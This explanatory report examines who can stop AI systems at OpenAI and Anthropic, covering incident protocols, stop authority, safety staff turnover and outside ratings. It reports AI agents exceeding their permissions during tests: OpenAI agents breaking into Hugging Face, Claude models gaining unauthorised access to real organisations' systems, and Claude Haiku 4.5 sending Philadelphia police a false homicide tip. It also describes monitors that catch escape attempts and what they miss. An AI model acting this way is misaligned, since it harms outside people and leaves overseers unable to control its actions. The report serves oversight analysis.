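In August, OpenAI was still working out who would decide what in such an incident. Its planned protocol would specify which behaviour staff must report and which teams must respond, and clarify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Clear authority over restarts might have helped most in July, when the tests resumed before anyone had connected the earlier warnings.

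### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company then paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. OpenAI is not known to have set comparable conditions before its restart on 7 July.

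Anthropic also automated part of the decision to stop. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. The program blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person, so stopping the task doesn't depend on someone recognising the danger in time.

But such a program stops only what its designers thought to look for. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, entering personal data,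 buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from filling in forms. Since the model was allowed to use the web, a program that looked for escapes might not have flagged the tip.

During an Anthropic test, an AI model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026), and it did little damage. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay is worrying because, until Anthropic noticed the tip, anyone at the company with the power to stop the test would have had no reason to use it.

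Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Bot Mutiny attributes the decision to the company, not to a named person. The suspension makes some tests less realistic, because a model that will browse real websites for customers has to be tested on something else. But it protects outsiders while Anthropic improves its monitoring, and it requires those who want to restore access to show that the monitoring works.

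### What a board can decide in advance

A board cannot make decisions like the one on 27 June, because even a committee that met weekly would usually learn of an alert days after the staff on duty had dealt with it. The power to replace directors does not help an engineer on duty decide whether a strange alert is serious.

Directors can still influence that decision beforehand. They can ask who is on duty at night, whether that person may stop a test without calling a manager, and who has to agree before it restarts. They can also require a report on every serious alert that staff dismissed. With such a requirement, OpenAI's directors might have read about the June alert, though perhaps not before the break-in.

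The right to stop work is of little use if nobody recognises the danger, as happened on the Deepwater Horizon rig, where every worker had that right. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The false tip supports this argument, since better monitors might have caught it. In the case of the June alert, staff detected the activity but misjudged how serious it was. The June responders also needed to know what their colleagues had seen in May.

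### Named owners, tested stops and published clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures that would make it clearer who can stop a system.

The first proposal is to name a person responsible for every consequential decision. Before anyone acts, a record would set out who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be undone. The public would see a summary that names the person who decided but not those who objected, so that junior staff could object without being punished for it. Every AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless someone renewed it.

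Of the three measures, this one might have helped most at OpenAI. On 27 June, someone would have had to write down why the test should continue. The people handling the crash on 5 July could have learned about the agents' messages from that record. An expiry date would have helped too, because continuing the test would eventually have required a decision.

The second measure is a supervisor with the power to stop certain actions, such as letting agents operate outside their test environment. The supervisor's team would work inside the company with the same access as employees, but a fund shared by all participating developers would pay for it. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with such access. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this a good step, but point out that those evaluators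 could only observe and warn.

They also want companies to show that a stop works, either by using it or by testing it in front of an independent observer. A company that has done neither should say so. A drill at OpenAI in the spring might have revealed that staff could not quickly find every copy of a model. It would have been less likely to reveal how staff might misjudge a real alert, because people in a drill expect to find a danger.

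The third measure is to publish how long each new generation of AI took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Neither figure would prove a model safe, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. But if building kept getting faster while reviews did not, outsiders could see that unanswered questions were accumulating.

Publishing these times would not have helped anyone on duty in June, but a related proposal might have. Under it, the company would commit in advance to what it must finish, including reviewing serious incidents, before taking the next step. OpenAI could not then have restarted its tests on 7 July until someone had looked into the earlier warnings.

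The evidence for these proposals is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from referees to bank supervisors, and acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures would work. Three of the four authors disclose that they develop tools for reviewing decisions. One of their examples shows the limits of formal power. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

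### The cost of false alarms

If many people can easily stop a system, they will often stop it for no good reason. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a week, one test a year is dangerous, and its monitors wrongly flag 0.5 percent of the harmless tests. Staff would receive about 2,600 false alarms a year. If they could rule out 90 percent of these within 30 minutes, they would still pause 260 harmless tests. At $20,000 per pause, the pauses would cost $5.2 million a year, which is worth paying only if catching the dangerous test prevents more harm than that.

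The effect on the staff may be worse than the cost. Staff who assumed every alarm was false would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but would miss the only one that mattered. Pressure to find the danger in every alert could also wear them out. OpenAI's 30-minute rule helps because it doesn't depend on staff guessing how likely the danger is, but tired staff may start to accept weak proof. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act. A company could similarly have someone recheck a sample of the alerts its on-call staff dismissed.

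Naming the person responsible could also lead to more needless stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that people who face too much personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, which for a duty officer is usually to stop. The researchers would judge the officer on whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time, not on how it turned out. This only reduces the problem, because reviewers already know the outcome.

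The objection also depends on what people are stopping. A test has no customers, and if staff can save its progress and resume later, a pause might cost $2,000 instead of $20,000. The 260 needless pauses would then cost $520,000 a year. Pausing a large training run is much more expensive. A developer could therefore let any responder pause a test, but require more senior approval for longer pauses of training runs, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

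The number of stops is a poor measure of how well such rules work, just as the number of vetoes is a poor measure of a safety committee. Frequent stops may mean either that staff are alert or that many tests are badly designed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead count the decisions that changed after someone objected, before a stop was needed. On 27 June, an objection from the team that had seen the agents' messages in May might have changed the advice, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone asked that team.

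## What safety staff and outside experts report

Who an engineer reports to partly determines whether their warning about a model reaches someone willing to act on it. AI developers rarely publish organisation charts, so most public information about their safety teams' place in the company comes from leaked memos and news of departures.

### Safety under the head of research

OpenAI's arrangement is the best documented. In July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* notes that this was the second such move in less than two years. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Glaese reports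 to Chen. If Chen reports to Sam Altman, two managers separate Altman from the head of safety systems, and both are also responsible for producing new models.

Chen argued that the change would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A team that sees a model only at the end has to judge it before a fixed launch date, as the testers of GPT-4o did. Chen also told staff that release cycles had become much shorter, which would leave even less time for a final check.

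Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division is less independent and less able to delay a product. The Columbia investigation and the bank study of risk officers who reported to the board both support this view.

Eleven weeks after news of the reorganisation broke, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems its researchers had found. This counts in Chen's favour, since researchers evidently passed bad results up the new reporting chain. But nobody outside the company knows whether Glaese or Chen had wanted to launch the model, and the decision would be a harder test of the arrangement if they had.

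### How often the people change

Three people have led safety systems at OpenAI since the start of 2024: Lilian Weng, Heidecke and Jain. Whole teams have also disappeared.

| OpenAI team | Ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people | May 2024 | Dissolved after both its leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Dissolved when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
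| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Disbanded after 16 months; its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness, which monitored catastrophic risks | August 2026 | Duties passed to other groups |

The last entry is based on OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so its details deserve some caution. Moving a team's work elsewhere can leave nobody whose main job is to ask whether a model is too dangerous, even if the amount of work stays the same. The people who take over the work may also have a product to finish.

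Achiam resigned four days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, followed in August after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists these exits alongside those of several business executives. One of its sources called the executive departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Outsiders cannot tell whether that description applied to anyone in safety.

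Heidecke's departure became public on 10 July, three days after OpenAI restarted the hacking tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain lists the timing among the circumstances that raise questions about the company's oversight, but does not establish that he left over the tests. A reorganisation could still have made the earlier warnings harder to piece together, because people who change jobs take their memory of what happened in May with them.

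Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave an older estimate of turnover among staff below the leadership. He told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence. He described them as "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. If ordinary turnover were 20 percent a year, about six of the 30 would have left in a year, compared with the roughly 14 who did leave. But this is one former employee's count, and some of the 14 may have followed friends to better jobs.

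### The other developers

Anthropic has given the role of Responsible Scaling Officer to co-founders rather than to a hired safety chief. Sam McCandlish held it until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, who was also the chief science officer, took over. A chief executive would find it harder to ignore or dismiss a co-founder than an ordinary employee. But a co-founder has also helped build the company's strategy and owns a lot of its stock, so he may be slow to conclude that the strategy is dangerous.

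Much less is public about the position of safety heads at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stepped down in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A new chief executive may not share the old one's interest in a safety team's work, so the team's standing can change even if its place on the organization chart stays the same. At xAI, three members of an already small safety team left around the time of the Grok scandal.

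None of the five companies routinely publishes how many people report directly to its chief executive, so the research on spans of control cannot be applied to them with confidence.

### What the people who left objected to

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities until they reached a "breaking point", as Fortune (2025) recounts. Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike went to work for Anthropic.

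The dispute was partly about computing power. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, but the team received only about 1 to 2 percent, according to New Yorker reporting cited by Tech Brew. Researchers who cannot run their experiments have little to show a sceptical executive, so their computing budget affects their influence over decisions even though it gives them no formal vote. Altman later told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, though he said OpenAI would still run safety projects.

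David Robinson left OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued more broadly that the company had thrived by trial and error, and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care. He cited its failure to contain its models during testing.

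Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

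This reply addresses the backups better than the pace. Robinson thought the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and a company can keep rushing even after it adds a lot of monitoring. But OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 days before his essay appeared, so it could at least stop a sprint. He was well placed to see how launches were prepared, but it is less clear whether he could also see the decisions made above him.

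Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate for the pressure on it. In his account, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) adds that he worried that people underestimate what AI can do.

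More computing power might have kept Leike at OpenAI, and a slower schedule might have kept Robinson. But probably no change to Anthropic's internal structure would have satisfied Coxon, who said that competitors' speed was pushing every developer to move fast. A safety officer with an absolute veto could stop Anthropic's models but not its competitors'.

### Leaving and staying

Coxon gave up money by resigning two months before his equity was due to vest, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. This makes it likely that he meant what he wrote, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

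Lawfare published a stronger version of this argument after the departures from OpenAI in 2024. According to this argument, employees of a leading developer who believe that AI could be deadly have perhaps the best opportunity anywhere to make it safer. If they leave, they must have concluded that the company had abandoned its commitment to safety work. The article considers other explanations, such as that the staff were exaggerating their fears or that the company had found its systems would never be dangerous.

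The argument is too strong. Leike could continue similar research at Anthropic, so he did not give up that opportunity by leaving OpenAI. Weng joined Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company. People also leave because they are tired or ill, or because they dislike a new manager. A resignation is better evidence when the person explains it, loses something by it and does not go to a competitor. Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry, meets all three conditions.

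A resignation can also make the company less safe. In the earlier example of a panel that needs two of three approvals, about 10 percent of unsafe models get through. If one reviewer resigns in protest and the company appoints someone who approves half of unsafe models instead of a fifth, the share rises to 20 percent. If a second reviewer leaves and gets a similar replacement, it reaches 35 percent. The people who resign would have to achieve a lot outside the company to make up for this.

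Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, chose to stay. In a public reply to Coxon, he wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He and Coxon seem to disagree more about where a worried person can do the most good than about the danger.

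Current staff usually have a financial reason to think well of their employer, since many hold its stock. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is more credible than most staff statements because it goes against that incentive. He made it about a month before the company filed its prospectus, when it was inconvenient for the company. It also suggests that a senior researcher there can criticise the company openly, though a junior one might not feel as safe doing so.

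Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took the opposite side in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). If only a few people followed this advice, developers would lose some of their most cautious reviewers and carry on, but if nearly everyone did, the companies might have to change course, as the 2023 staff letter forced OpenAI's board to. That letter worked because almost the whole company signed it. A developer could keep training models without its safety team for quite a while, so Bengio's advice would put much more pressure on the companies if the engineers who train the models took it too.

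### Reporting a concern without resigning

Staff who want to complain without resigning need somewhere to take their complaint. They can report a possible breach of Anthropic's scaling policy anonymously or by name, and Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record what it finds, and protect them from retaliation. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly instead of waiting for the quarterly update, and it may also tell the public.

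The procedure covers only breaches of the policy, so it would not have covered Coxon's complaint. An employee who thought that Anthropic was following its rules but that the rules were too weak would have nothing to report. Now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, even training a more capable model without adequate safeguards might not break any rule.

Anthropic also limits its use of non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticise a company. It will not impose them in a way that discourages current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and any such clause must leave people free to disclose that it exists. These limits affect what outsiders can infer when staff stay silent. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that could cost them their vested equity if they criticised it. OpenAI then dropped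 the practice, but before that, a former employee's silence was very weak evidence that they had been content.

Outsiders can learn little about how often staff use internal reporting channels. Anthropic's policy does not require it to publish the number of reports, and OpenAI's anonymous hotline is no easier to assess. California's SB 53 adds legal protection for whistleblowers, but it mainly helps people who are already prepared to come forward. The best-known case of an employee alerting a director is still the hallway conversation about the GPT-4 test in India. A formal channel would have left a record, and the employee might not have had to rely on running into the right person.

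### What experts recommended in 2023

Surveys and ratings avoid some of the problems of relying on people who choose to speak out. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what developers should do, and 51 (55 percent) replied.

On average, respondents agreed with every statement, including structural proposals such as appointing a chief risk officer and setting up a board risk committee. Ninety-eight percent somewhat or strongly agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and have people attack their models to find weaknesses.

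The agreement is impressive partly because it included people who worked for the developers. But respondents could endorse all 50 practices without giving anything up. They did not have to say which practices they would drop in a conflict, for example if an outside audit would delay a release by two months, or who should prevail if the risk officer and the chief executive disagree. The 41 people who did not reply may also have been less enthusiastic. The survey shows what informed people thought sensible in 2023, before most of the episodes that have since put these practices under pressure.

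### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades companies on what they do. The institute's staff collect evidence in six areas, including governance and accountability, and a panel of outside experts assigns letter grades. The evidence comes mainly from public documents, and also from companies that agree to answer a questionnaire.

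In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta and xAI were in the D range. The governance grades depend partly on a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after press coverage of its exit agreements.

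The grades are useful for comparing what companies commit to in public, and a poor grade can embarrass a company into publishing more. They are a weaker guide to real authority. The panel can read a policy that lets staff report concerns anonymously, but it cannot see whether someone who did so later received a smaller bonus. A company that publishes a lot also gives the panel more to reward than one that is careful but secretive.

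Outside raters' grades also go out of date quickly. The December 2025 grades came before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI broke up two more of its safety teams, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Much of what raters read about a model comes from safety reports like Robinson's. He wrote them for 12 launches and still concluded that the company was not careful enough.
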